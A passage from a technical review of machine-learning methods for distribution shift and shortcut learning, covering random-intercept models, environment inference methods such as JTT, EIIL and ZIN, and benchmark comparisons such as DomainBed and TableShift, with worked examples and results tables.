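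ERM would reach the same average prediction with data from enough hospitals and a flexible enough model. The random-intercept model can help when there are few training hospitals, because aₑ accounts for differences in their overall rates, which makes the network less likely to learn features that merely identify the hospital.

The random-intercept model did better than ERM, IRM and V-REx on simulated data, on a version of Colored MNIST, and on tissue images from hospitals absent from the training data. In the simulation, it came close to the best possible predictor when the environment only raised or lowered the outcome. When the environment also changed the effect of an input, it was still the best of the four methods but was further from the best possible predictor.

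A test on molecules is harder to interpret. In four tasks, models predicted whether a molecule is active in a laboratory test. The random-intercept model was 77% to 91% accurate, compared with 65% to 81% for ERM and 65% to 88% for the invariance methods. But in two of the tasks, its accuracy hardly varied between repetitions, as would happen if it gave the more common answer for every molecule. In one of these two, its accuracy was 86.6%. If the other 13.4% of molecules are the rarer class, predicting a 13.4% chance of that class for every molecule would give a mean squared error of 0.116, slightly better than the model's 0.120. The other methods may have scored worse mainly because they were overconfident.

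Slavutsky and Blei also analyse when each approach is preferable. Up to a constant, the information about the label that a representation loses is the sum of two quantities. One is how much the label still depends on the environment once we know the representation. The other is how much the discarded details would have revealed about the label within an environment. Invariance methods reduce the first quantity but may increase the second. They are close to optimal when the environment has little direct effect on the label and the inputs reveal the stable causes almost completely. The random-intercept model is preferable when the inputs reflect those causes only indirectly and details linked to the environment supply some of the missing information.

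The random-intercept model lets only one number, the intercept, vary between environments. This can represent a stricter diagnostic criterion but not a feature whose effect reverses, so the model does not protect against the shortcut in the core-and-shortcut example.

### Telling the model where it is

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines posterior drift as a Y|X-shift in which the best prediction for the same input differs substantially between environments. Its domain-informed ERM trains a predictor f(x, m) that takes the usual inputs x and a description m of the environment, minimizing the average loss over the pooled data. For example, a hospital that knows its own diagnostic criteria could supply them as m.

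They prove that ordinary pooled ERM is suboptimal under two conditions:

- For every x and m, the most likely label is more probable than the runner-up by at least γ.
- If we draw an input and then two descriptions independently from those that occur with it, the best labels under the two descriptions differ with probability at least ε.

The error rate of the best pooled predictor then exceeds that of the best informed one by at least γε/2. A pooled predictor gives one answer for each input, so whenever the best label differs between the two descriptions, its answer is wrong under at least one of them. It therefore differs from the best informed label with probability at least ε/2, and each time it does, the probability of error rises by at least γ.

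For example, half of hospitals might use the strict criterion and half the lenient one, with 20% of patients falling between the two. If the criterion and the image together determine the label with 90% certainty, γ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. On average, two random hospitals disagree about half of the patients in between, so ε is 0.1. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 4 percentage points. The actual gain is 8 points, because the pooled model is right about only half of the patients in between and the informed model is right about 90% of them.

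If one rule is best in every environment, a description of the environment cannot improve on the best pooled predictor, although it can help a model too simple to learn that rule. Zhu and colleagues tested this on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Adding a description of the style raised accuracy from 95.0% to 95.4% with features from a small image model. With features from a large model, accuracy was 98.6% with or without the description.

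The largest gain came on a task where people had rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale and often disagreed. Fine-tuning the language model BERT on the sentences alone gave 49.1% accuracy. Adding the rater's age, politics, income and other personal details gave 90.5%. This is surprisingly high, since people with similar backgrounds also disagree. Zhu and colleagues do not state whether the test raters were absent from the training data. If some were present, the model could have used their detailed profiles to recognize them and learn their habits. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on fixed features, adding the profile raised accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. A linear classifier can use a profile only to shift all of a rater's scores in the same way, so such shifts explain little of the disagreement.

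### Working out the environment from unlabelled inputs

Often nobody has a useful description of the environment, but unlabelled inputs from it are available. In marginal transfer learning, which dates from 2011, the predictor receives the case to be classified and a summary of the environment's inputs. Adaptive risk minimization (ARM) uses a neural network to learn this summary by averaging features over the other inputs. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, argue that an average dilutes the few examples that matter for a particular case. Their method, in-context risk minimization (ICRM), gives the earlier inputs one by one to a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, and the transformer learns which inputs to use.

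Unlabelled inputs can be surprisingly informative. In the core-and-shortcut example, let r be the shortcut's reliability. The two features agree with each other when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

0.75r + 0.25(1 − r) = 0.25 + 0.5r.

The core feature and the shortcut agree 70% and 65% of the time in the two training environments but only 30% of the time in deployment. We can measure this agreement without labels. If the core feature is still right 75% of the time, 30% agreement implies that the shortcut is right only 10% of the time (r = 0.1), so the best rule is to predict the opposite of the shortcut. But a model trained only on environments with 65% and 70% agreement would have to extrapolate a long way to learn this. Reddy and colleagues report that, on a real medical dataset, ERM remained competitive with a method based on the same principle.

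However, unlabelled inputs cannot distinguish two hospitals that have the same kinds of patient and the same scanners but different diagnostic criteria. Gupta and colleagues therefore assume in their theory that the context reveals whatever matters about the environment. ICRM is equivalent to ERM when it has no context, and it approaches the best predictor for the environment as the context grows.

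The table shows average accuracy in new environments.

| Dataset and environments | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 25 examples | ICRM, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, by writer | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Digits, by angle of rotation | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Tumour images, by hospital | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Everyday images, by type of corruption | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% |

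Adaptation clearly helps with handwriting, where the same stroke can be a 1 from one writer and a letter from another. When the training contexts mixed examples from all writers, accuracy with 25 examples fell from 87.2% to 81.1%, so the model was using information about the writer. On the tumour images, the model achieved nearly all of its improvement over ERM without any context, so the improvement must have come from how it was trained and not from adapting to the new hospital.

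Evidence from 2025 is more modest. Zhu and colleagues predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews written by 1,334 people who were not in the training data. Giving the model 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings, raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%. This 1.2-point gain is barely larger than the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across three runs, which was 1.1 points. Zhu and colleagues also cite a comparison across ten datasets in which methods that used unlabelled data often failed to beat ERM.

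### Shifts made of many small changes

Environments can also differ in too many small ways to describe. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) models this by dividing the target distribution into many small pieces of equal probability and multiplying the probability of each piece by a random positive weight to get a source distribution. Each piece contains both inputs and outcomes, so P(X) and P(Y|X) change together and no relationship is exactly invariant.

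Under this model, the average of every quantity shifts by a roughly normal amount. The variance of that shift is the quantity's own variance times a factor that is the same for inputs and outcomes. We can therefore compare inputs to estimate how far each source is from the target, even without target labels, and use the estimates to weight the sources. If two sources have independent shifts with factors of 1 and 4, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a combined factor of 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. Using only the better source gives 1, and equal weights give 1.25.

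Jeong and Rothenhäusler tried this on census data, predicting incomes in other US states from Californian and Puerto Rican records. They chose one weight for each source so that the weighted mix of about 500 occupations matched the target state's. For Washington, adding Puerto Rican data steadily increased the error, whether they counted all records equally or weighted each one to correct for an X-shift. Their method gave the Puerto Rican data almost no weight and avoided most of this increase. For Texas, a little Puerto Rican data helped every method, but only theirs kept the benefit as the amount grew.

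The assumption that one factor applies to everything is strong, but we can check part of it by comparing many averages between datasets. Jeong and Rothenhäusler found the expected normal pattern in gene activity across human tissues. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) uses a similar check on data from different stores, and *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) applies the model to studies that several research teams repeated under the same protocol. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) adds a systematic shift, which can be learned, before the random one. It is then difficult to correct the systematic shift without also fitting the random one.

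Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, used a similar model to predict employment among asylum seekers in the Netherlands, where such predictions can help decide which of 35 regions to send people to. The goal is to predict employment over the first two years, but the latest arrivals with two years of data came at least two years ago, and the labour market has changed since. The researchers compared three strategies:

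- The standard strategy trains on two-year employment among the older arrivals.
- The proxy strategy trains on first-year employment, which is also available for more recent arrivals.
- The hybrid strategy uses the older arrivals to learn how two-year employment depends on first-year employment and personal characteristics. It then fills in the missing two-year figures for the more recent arrivals and trains on those as well.

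In their theory, the error from each shift equals the shift's strength multiplied by the outcome variation that the model leaves unexplained. First-year employment explains about 62% of the variation in two-year employment, so the hybrid strategy is much less sensitive to the shift between older and more recent arrivals. The table shows squared errors, multiplied by 1,000, for people who arrived in the summer of 2018. For the last three rows, the researchers scrambled part of the data to make the problem harder.

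| Data | Standard | Proxy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 10.1 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Weaker link between first-year and two-year employment | 10.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Stronger shift | 12.6 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Both | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.2 |

The hybrid strategy reduced the error by 20% to 25% on the actual data. Nobody can observe how one person would have fared in all 35 regions, so Bansak and colleagues measured errors against the predictions of a model trained on all the data, including what later happened to the 2018 arrivals.

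They also predicted the second-grade test scores of 3,033 children in Tennessee, using earlier scores or attendance as the proxy. The hybrid strategy did about as well as the others or better throughout. But the researchers created the shift by shuffling the children's characteristics, so the experiment does not show whether real changes in schools follow the model.

The theory also assumes that successive shifts are unrelated and average out to zero. If a pandemic disrupts one year and conditions then return to normal, the older data are the better guide, and the hybrid strategy can do worse than the standard one.

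### Average error or worst-case error

Partial pooling, random-intercept models and domain-informed ERM are all designed to give a low average error over future environments, while DRO is designed to give a low error in the worst one. In the hospital-stay example, partial pooling with four labelled cases has an average squared error of 0.5. But at an unusual hospital where stays are 5 days longer than predicted, it corrects for only half of the difference on average, and its squared error is 6.5. If we instead choose w to minimize the worst error over all hospitals where stays are within 5 days of the predictions, w rises from 0.5 to 0.96. The worst error falls from 6.5 to 0.96, but the average error nearly doubles to 0.93.

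Better information about the environment can reduce both errors. With 36 labelled cases, partial pooling's average error is 0.10 and its error at the unusual hospital is about 0.34. Unlabelled context can also improve accuracy in the environments where a model does worst. In the handwriting experiment, accuracy for the worst writer was 59.0% under ERM and 70.6% under ICRM with 100 examples. But adaptation can also sharply reduce accuracy. Gupta and colleagues tested TENT, which adjusts a model to make its predictions on unlabelled inputs more confident. On the corrupted everyday images, its average accuracy fell from 31.7% to 1.6% after 25 examples.

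Average performance over future environments is meaningful only if those environments come from the same population as the training ones. A company that sells one model to hundreds of similar hospitals can reasonably aim for a good average. A single hospital that suspects it is unusual has more reason to care about the worst case, and a few dozen labelled cases of its own may help it more than a guarantee about average or worst-case performance.

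## Can useful groups be found when none are labelled?

Group DRO and the invariance methods require the group or environment of each training example, which many datasets don't record. Several methods try to infer the groups from the pooled inputs and labels. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved that the pooled data alone cannot be enough, using a counterexample with the same numbers as the core-and-shortcut example.

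### Two worlds with the same pooled data

Call the two features A and B. In the pooled data, A agrees with the label 75% of the time and B 85% of the time, which gives four kinds of case:

| | B agrees with the label | B disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| A agrees with the label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| A disagrees | 21.25% | 3.75% |

So far, A has been the core feature, right 75% of the time in both environments, and B the shortcut, right 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Now suppose that B is right 85% of the time in both environments, while A is right 70% of the time in one and 80% in the other. The averages are the same, so all four percentages are too. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data must therefore return the same model in both cases, even though dropping B is the right choice in the first and the wrong choice in the second.

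Lin and colleagues built the second dataset as a counterpart to Colored MNIST, in which colour has a stable relation to the label and the digit's shape is the shortcut. In both test sets, the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Two methods in the table are designed to correct for shortcuts without environment labels. One is environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), explained below, and the other is Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model fits poorly.

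| Method | Uses environment labels | Colored MNIST | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL does as well as IRM on the standard benchmark but fails on its twin. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that any pooled distribution with shortcuts could also have come from a process with a different set of core features.

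### What side information is enough

Lin and colleagues then ask what would make the problem solvable. They suppose that each example comes with some extra information Z, such as the time or place of recording, and they give two conditions on it:

- Once we know the core features, no way of splitting the data by Z helps to predict the label.
- For every shortcut, some way of splitting the data by Z changes the shortcut's relation to the label.

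For classification by feature selection, and under some regularity assumptions, their method identifies the core features if and only if both conditions hold. The first condition rules out any Z that directly causes the label or results from it. For a sepsis model, the year of admission might qualify if only the hospital's equipment changed over time, but not if the hospital also changed its definition of sepsis. A later prescription of antibiotics would not qualify, because it depends on the diagnosis.

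The method, also called ZIN, trains two parts against each other. One part uses only Z to sort examples into environments so that a separate classifier for each environment would improve as much as possible on a shared one. The other part learns features that keep this improvement small.

In one test, Lin and colleagues trained models on houses built up to 1950 and predicted the prices of newer ones, using the year of construction as Z. The mean squared error was 0.33 for ZIN, 0.48 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM with hand-chosen ten-year periods. In another test, models had to tell whether a celebrity was smiling when gender was a shortcut. ZIN received other attributes, such as youth and eyeglasses, but not gender. Its worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one such attribute, the same as ERM's, and 67.3% with seven. IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%.

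The choice of Z also mattered for classifying land cover in Africa from satellite data collected elsewhere. ZIN was 66.1% accurate with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, while ERM was 58.3% accurate. Climate breaks the first condition because it helps determine what grows in a place.

### Learning from the first model's mistakes

Without side information, a method has to assume something about how shortcuts behave. A common assumption is that ordinary training picks up the shortcut first, so that the examples it gets wrong are mostly those where the shortcut fails. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turn this into a short procedure (JTT):

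1. Train a model with ERM, and stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model from the start, counting each of those examples λ times.

Early stopping matters because a large network would eventually fit every training example and leave nothing to collect.

In the example with two features, the first model follows B, so its errors are the 15% of cases where B is wrong. The second model is trained with those cases weighted λ times. B alone is right in 21.25% of all cases and A alone in 11.25%, so when the features disagree, the second model follows A once λ exceeds 21.25/11.25 ≈ 1.9. Both are right in 63.75% of cases and both are wrong in 3.75%, so once λ exceeds 63.75/3.75 = 17, the second model also predicts the opposite of their shared value when they agree, and therefore the opposite of B in every case.

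| Weight λ | Rule | Accuracy on data like the training data | In deployment, if B falls to 10% | In deployment, if A falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.9 | Follow B | 85% | 10% | 85% |
| 1.9 to 17 | Follow A | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Above 17 | Opposite of B | 15% | 90% | 15% |

The last two columns show the two cases Lin and colleagues describe. A moderate weight greatly improves the model in one case and badly harms it in the other.

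On the usual benchmarks, the assumption holds well enough for JTT to improve worst-group accuracy a lot. In CivilComments, the task is to recognize toxic online comments, and mentions of certain demographic groups act as a shortcut.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO, with training groups labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
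| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

The set of errors is a rough substitute for group labels. On Waterbirds it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. Many of the other errors were waterbirds on water, where the shortcut works but the class is rare. Removing them from the set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so JTT was also correcting for unequal class sizes. Replacing each error with a random example from the same group made almost no difference (86.0% worst-group accuracy), which suggests that only the mix of groups in the set matters.

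Unlike JTT, CVaR training reselects its high-loss examples at every step, and it reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. When Liu and colleagues updated JTT's error set every 10 passes through the data, its accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 77.1%, compared with 88.6% with updates every 50. They do not have a full explanation, but one likely reason is that the second model's errors come less and less from the shortcut as training corrects for it.

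### Inferring environments from a model's errors

EIIL starts from the same assumption but produces environments, which an invariance method or group DRO can then use. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, describe three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Keep it fixed, give each training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 or 2, and adjust these probabilities to make IRM's penalty for the reference model as large as possible.
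3. Train a new model on the inferred environments.

If the reference model relies only on the shortcut, the split that most violates invariance puts every case where the shortcut is right in one environment and every case where it is wrong in the other. In the example, B's reliability is then 100% in one environment and 0% in the other, a much larger gap than the original 90% and 80%. A's reliability is 75% in both. On Colored MNIST, EIIL scored 68.4%, and IRM with the original environments scored 65.5%.

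EIIL goes through the steps once. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between the second and third steps, and found no benefit.

EIIL's performance depends on its reference model. Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST, which changes how well shape predicts the label compared with colour. With more than 20% wrong labels, ERM relied on colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With fewer than 10%, ERM relied on shape and did well, but EIIL failed because it treated shape as the unstable feature. EIIL worked at every noise level when they gave it a reference model built by hand to use only colour, but building such a model requires knowing the shortcut.

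Choosing each example's environment freely causes a second problem. A simplified version of EIIL takes examples with similar predictions from the reference model and separates them into environments by label. Several splits do this equally well, including one that puts all the positive examples in one environment and all the negative ones in the other. The environment then determines the label, so even the core feature looks unstable. Lin and colleagues show that this freedom violates their first condition.

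### Alternating between clusters and stable features

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, use a procedure that does alternate. Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM) divides the recorded features into stable and variable ones, and at the start counts all of them as variable. It then repeats two steps:

1. Cluster the examples by how the outcome depends on the variable features. Each cluster has its own regression model, and an example is more likely to join a cluster whose model predicts it well.
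2. Treat the clusters as environments, select the features whose relation to the outcome is stable across them, and move all the others to the variable set.

Leaving the stable features out of the clustering should make the clusters differ more, because only the changing part of the relationship remains. More distinct clusters then make the stable features easier to find. The proof of this assumes that the stable features add at least as much information when a model moves between environments as they do within one. HRM also needs each recorded feature to be either stable or variable, so it suits tables better than pixels. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the same loop to features derived from a neural network.

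The repetition makes a large difference in simulations. In one regression task, 95% of the training data came from one environment and 5% from another where the shortcut was reversed. The highest error across ten test environments was 0.61 for ERM, 0.58 after one round of HRM and 0.47 after the full procedure. IRM had about the same error as the full procedure when it was given the true environment labels. HRM also had the lowest error in 16 of 18 test environments built from real data on insurance, incomes and house prices. But when Lin and colleagues tested HRM on a simulated classification task, its accuracy was about 50% in every setting, no better than guessing.

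### Measuring how much a split helps

A different approach is to ask which split would improve predictions most, without first deciding which features are shortcuts. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Heterogeneity*, measure this using the idea of usable information from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Let V be a set of models, such as all linear ones. The usable information that X carries about Y is

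I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

where H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that any model in V can achieve with X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. Unlike ordinary mutual information, this depends on what the models can represent, and it is easier to estimate when X has many dimensions.

Now let E be a division of the data into subpopulations, each with its own best model from V. Predictive heterogeneity is the largest possible gain:

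max over E of I_V(X → Y | E) − I_V(X → Y).

If a treatment helps half of patients and harms the other half equally, data on who received it does not improve a pooled model's predictions, but it can greatly improve predictions when each half has its own model.

The allowed splits must be chosen carefully. In the two-feature example, B alone carries 0.39 bits of information about the label. Splitting the data into the true environments, where B's reliability is 90% and 80%, raises this by only 0.014 bits. Splitting it into cases where B matches the label and cases where it doesn't raises it by 0.61 bits, because B then determines the label exactly in each part. This gain would be just as large if all of B's errors were random noise. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model with random noise, the measure is zero if the split must keep the noise independent of the inputs.

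In their NeurIPS tutorial, Liu and colleagues apply the measure to two real problems, the first of which is predicting crop yields from climate. The algorithm found two subpopulations that closely matched the rice-growing and wheat-growing areas. Liu and colleagues recommend a separate model for each crop because the two respond differently to climate.

The second is using symptoms and existing diseases to predict which people with COVID-19 would die. The table lists the four most important features for the pooled model and for each of three learned groups.

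| Model | Most important features |
|---|---|
| Pooled (ERM) | Blood oxygen, kidney disease, neurological disease, diabetes |
| Group 0 | Blood oxygen, diabetes, kidney disease, neurological disease |
| Group 1 | Diabetes, blood oxygen, neurological disease, cardiovascular disease |
| Group 2 | Fever, cough, kidney disease, vomiting or diarrhoea |

The pooled model's list doesn't include fever or cough, although these were the most important features in group 2. The tutorial interprets the groups as different causes of death. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the crops, which had a known division to compare with. Using the groups for prediction is also harder, because a doctor would have to work out a new patient's group before knowing the outcome, whereas a farmer already knows which crop is in the field. The tutorial adds that the search needs to become more efficient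 before it can handle larger models and tasks.

### Showing the groups to a person

Slice discovery is the search for groups that a person can recognize and on which an existing model does badly. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays have learned to rely on the presence of chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. They often miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet received a drain, and hospital records may not identify which images show one.

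*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automates the search in three steps. It first converts each input into a vector, using a network trained to give matching images and text similar vectors. It then clusters the inputs by these vectors together with their true labels and the model's predictions, so that each cluster contains similar inputs with similar errors. Finally, it describes each cluster with the phrase whose vector best matches it.

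Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a known group on which the model did badly, because the group was rare, had many wrong labels or was one where a shortcut the model relied on failed. Domino found the group in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%. Failing to find such a group is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

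When it does succeed, a person can supply the information that the pooled data lack. A doctor who reads "no chest drain" knows that a drain is a treatment, not a sign of the disease, so the model should not depend on it. JTT and EIIL automate this judgement by assuming that whatever the first model learned is the shortcut.

### Choosing a model without group labels

For the JTT results above, Liu and colleagues trained without group labels but used group labels in the validation data to choose the weight λ, the number of training steps and other settings. In the two-feature example, choosing the weight by average accuracy on data like the training data gives a value below 1.9, which leaves the shortcut in place.

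The same thing happened on real images. These are worst-group accuracies under the two ways of choosing settings:

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR training | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

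A small number of labels is often enough. JTT kept its accuracy with 119 labelled validation images on Waterbirds and 993 on CelebA, although its Waterbirds accuracy fell to 76.0% when Liu and colleagues halved the 119. But somebody still has to know which attribute to label, and group discovery was meant to work without that knowledge.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts published worst-group accuracies by how much group information each method uses. The table shows a selection of them, which come from different studies, not one controlled comparison.

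| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| EIIL | Validation, to choose settings | 78.7% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| JTT | Validation, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation, to fit and choose | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| ProME | Validation, to fit and choose | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
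| Group DRO | Training, and validation to choose | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

XRM infers the groups without using group labels at any stage, yet its average of 83.1% almost equals group DRO's 83.4%. The collapse under average-accuracy selection is therefore avoidable on these benchmarks. But all three contain shortcuts that ordinary training readily learns. Lin and colleagues' theorem still applies to XRM, so for each benchmark there could be another dataset with the same pooled data on which the inferred groups would point to the wrong feature.

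ProME infers environments from a partly trained network. It averages the network's features over each class, then scores each example by how much closer it is to its own class's average than to the other class's. The lower-scoring half of the examples becomes one environment and the other half becomes the second. If the network has learned the shortcut, examples that contradict it should get low scores. In Waterbirds, the background contradicts the class in only about 5% of training images, so even if all of these fell in the low-scoring half, the background would still match the class in 90% of that half and 100% of the other.

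Training then continues with the penalties of both IRM and V-REx. ProME saves copies of the network at several points and afterwards refits the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data. It keeps the copy with the highest worst-group accuracy after refitting. Wang and colleagues argue that choosing before refitting can discard a network with good features just because its last layer uses them badly.

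Their own experiments suggest that the inferred environments contribute little to the final accuracy. On Waterbirds, they compared four variants of the first stage, including one without an invariance penalty. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting, but only from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards, and the variant without the penalty scored slightly higher than the standard one. In a shortened test on CivilComments, refitting reduced the spread between variants from 10.0 points to 0.3. ProME's lead on that dataset therefore probably has another cause, such as differences between the studies.

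The group labels matter much more. When Wang and colleagues kept the network the same but refitted its last layer on group-balanced training data instead of validation data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 73.8%. The training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, and the network had already been trained on all of them. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, the same change lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.8 points.

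## Do these methods beat ordinary training on real data?

Most of the large gains described so far come from datasets with one strong shortcut, which researchers built in or knew about beforehand. When the environments are real hospitals, schools, states or camera locations, large comparisons have mostly found that ERM does about as well as the methods designed for distribution shift. Researchers disagree about whether the methods don't work on such data or the test sets lack the kind of shift that the methods protect against.

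### The same tuning budget for every method

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for domain generalization, which means training on several environments to predict well in a new one. Each paper used its own networks, datasets and tuning, so a reported gain could come from any of these. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) introduced DomainBed, which runs every method under the same conditions. The first version had seven image datasets and nine methods, including ERM, IRM and group DRO with environments as groups. The environments in one dataset are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, and in another they are wildlife cameras in different places.

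DomainBed holds back one environment for testing, trains on the rest, and repeats this for every environment. For each method and test environment, it trains models with 20 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and penalty strength, and picks one model by a fixed rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, to see how much of any difference was luck. They trained 45,900 networks in all.

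With settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0%. The best method, CORAL, which gives the features the same means and covariances in every environment, averaged 67.2%. IRM averaged 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. On four datasets, ERM beat the best published result by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (randomly cropping and recolouring the training images), careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. The result shows that many earlier papers had compared their methods with a weak version of ERM. It does not refute those papers, because the same improvements might help their methods too.

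### Why the rule for choosing settings matters

In the core-and-shortcut example, suppose a method produces a model that uses the shortcut when the penalty is weak and one that uses the core feature when the penalty is strong. The choice of penalty strength then depends on the data used to compare the two models.

| Data used to choose | Accuracy of shortcut rule | Accuracy of core rule | Accuracy of chosen rule in deployment |
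|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from both training environments | 85% | 75% | 10% |
| Each training environment in turn, after training on the other | 85% | 75% | 10% |
| Data from the deployment environment | 10% | 75% | 75% |

The first two rules select the weak penalty and so lose any benefit the method could have had. DomainBed tested all three rules. The next table gives the results for Colored MNIST, averaged over its three environments, and for all seven datasets together.

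| Data used to choose | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | All datasets, ERM | All datasets, IRM | All datasets, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

On Colored MNIST, changing the rule for choosing settings moves IRM's accuracy by 34 points, far more than changing the method does under any one rule. The third rule needs labelled data from the target, so DomainBed includes it only as a reference and limits each method to 20 evaluations on the test environment, one per combination of settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

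IRM's small overall lead under the third rule comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 1.8 points less than ERM, and no method beats ERM by more than about 0.3 points. A poor selection rule therefore hides a real advantage on Colored MNIST but very little on the other datasets.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes another part of the design, the use of pretrained networks. Most of the networks start from weights pretrained on a large image collection, which the task definition does not address. A network pretrained on millions of photographs and then trained on sketches has in a sense already seen photographs, the environment that is supposed to be unseen.

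### Hospitals, schools and census tables

WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets, focuses on shifts that occur in practice. In its tumour images, the training data come from three hospitals and the test data from a fourth, and the way each laboratory stains its slides can act as a shortcut (*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, 2025). Zhu and colleagues list WILDS among the benchmarks on which ERM has proved hard to beat.

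*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks with tabular data. It kept only tasks in which well-tuned tree-based models lose a statistically significant amount of accuracy between the source and target data. The loss ranges from 1.3 points for predicting income in a new region to 34.5 points for predicting whether students at a new school will answer a question correctly. No method consistently beat the standard ones. Some robust methods narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy but also lowered source accuracy. A narrower gap is not worth much in itself, since a model that scores 80% in the source and 75% in the target is better in both than one that scores 74% and 73%.

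In TableShift, the gap was closely related to how much the outcome frequencies had changed, but methods designed for label shift did not remove it. IRM, V-REx and similar methods need more than one training environment, so they could run on only 10 of the 15 tasks.

The largest study of tabular data is the August 2025 revision of WhyShift, in which Wang and colleagues tested 45 methods in 90,000 configurations on 172 source-target pairs. Robust methods did no better than standard ones. In a closer look at DRO, they found that the type of model (LightGBM, for example) and the way of choosing settings affected performance more than the shape or size of the ambiguity set. If XGBoost beats DRO in TableShift, the reason may likewise be the type of model and not the training objective. TableShift's DRO methods all trained ordinary neural networks, while its standard methods included boosted trees,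 which are often the best choice for tabular data.

### A stronger version of ERM

The baseline has continued to improve. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, kept the ERM objective and tuned parts of the procedure that DomainBed had left fixed. A pretrained network can lose useful general features while it adapts to the training environments, and several of their changes limit this loss:

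- They train until accuracy on held-out source data stops improving, then train again on all the source data for the same number of steps.
- They train the new last layer alone for a few hundred steps before adjusting the rest of the network.
- They average the network's parameters over the course of training.
- They start from better pretrained weights.

The table shows average accuracy on five DomainBed datasets for two types of network, a ResNet-50 and a more recent vision transformer.

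| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2% | 61.1% |
| Best specialized method in the comparison | 68.1% | 78.6% |
| ERM++ | 68.9% | 78.6% |

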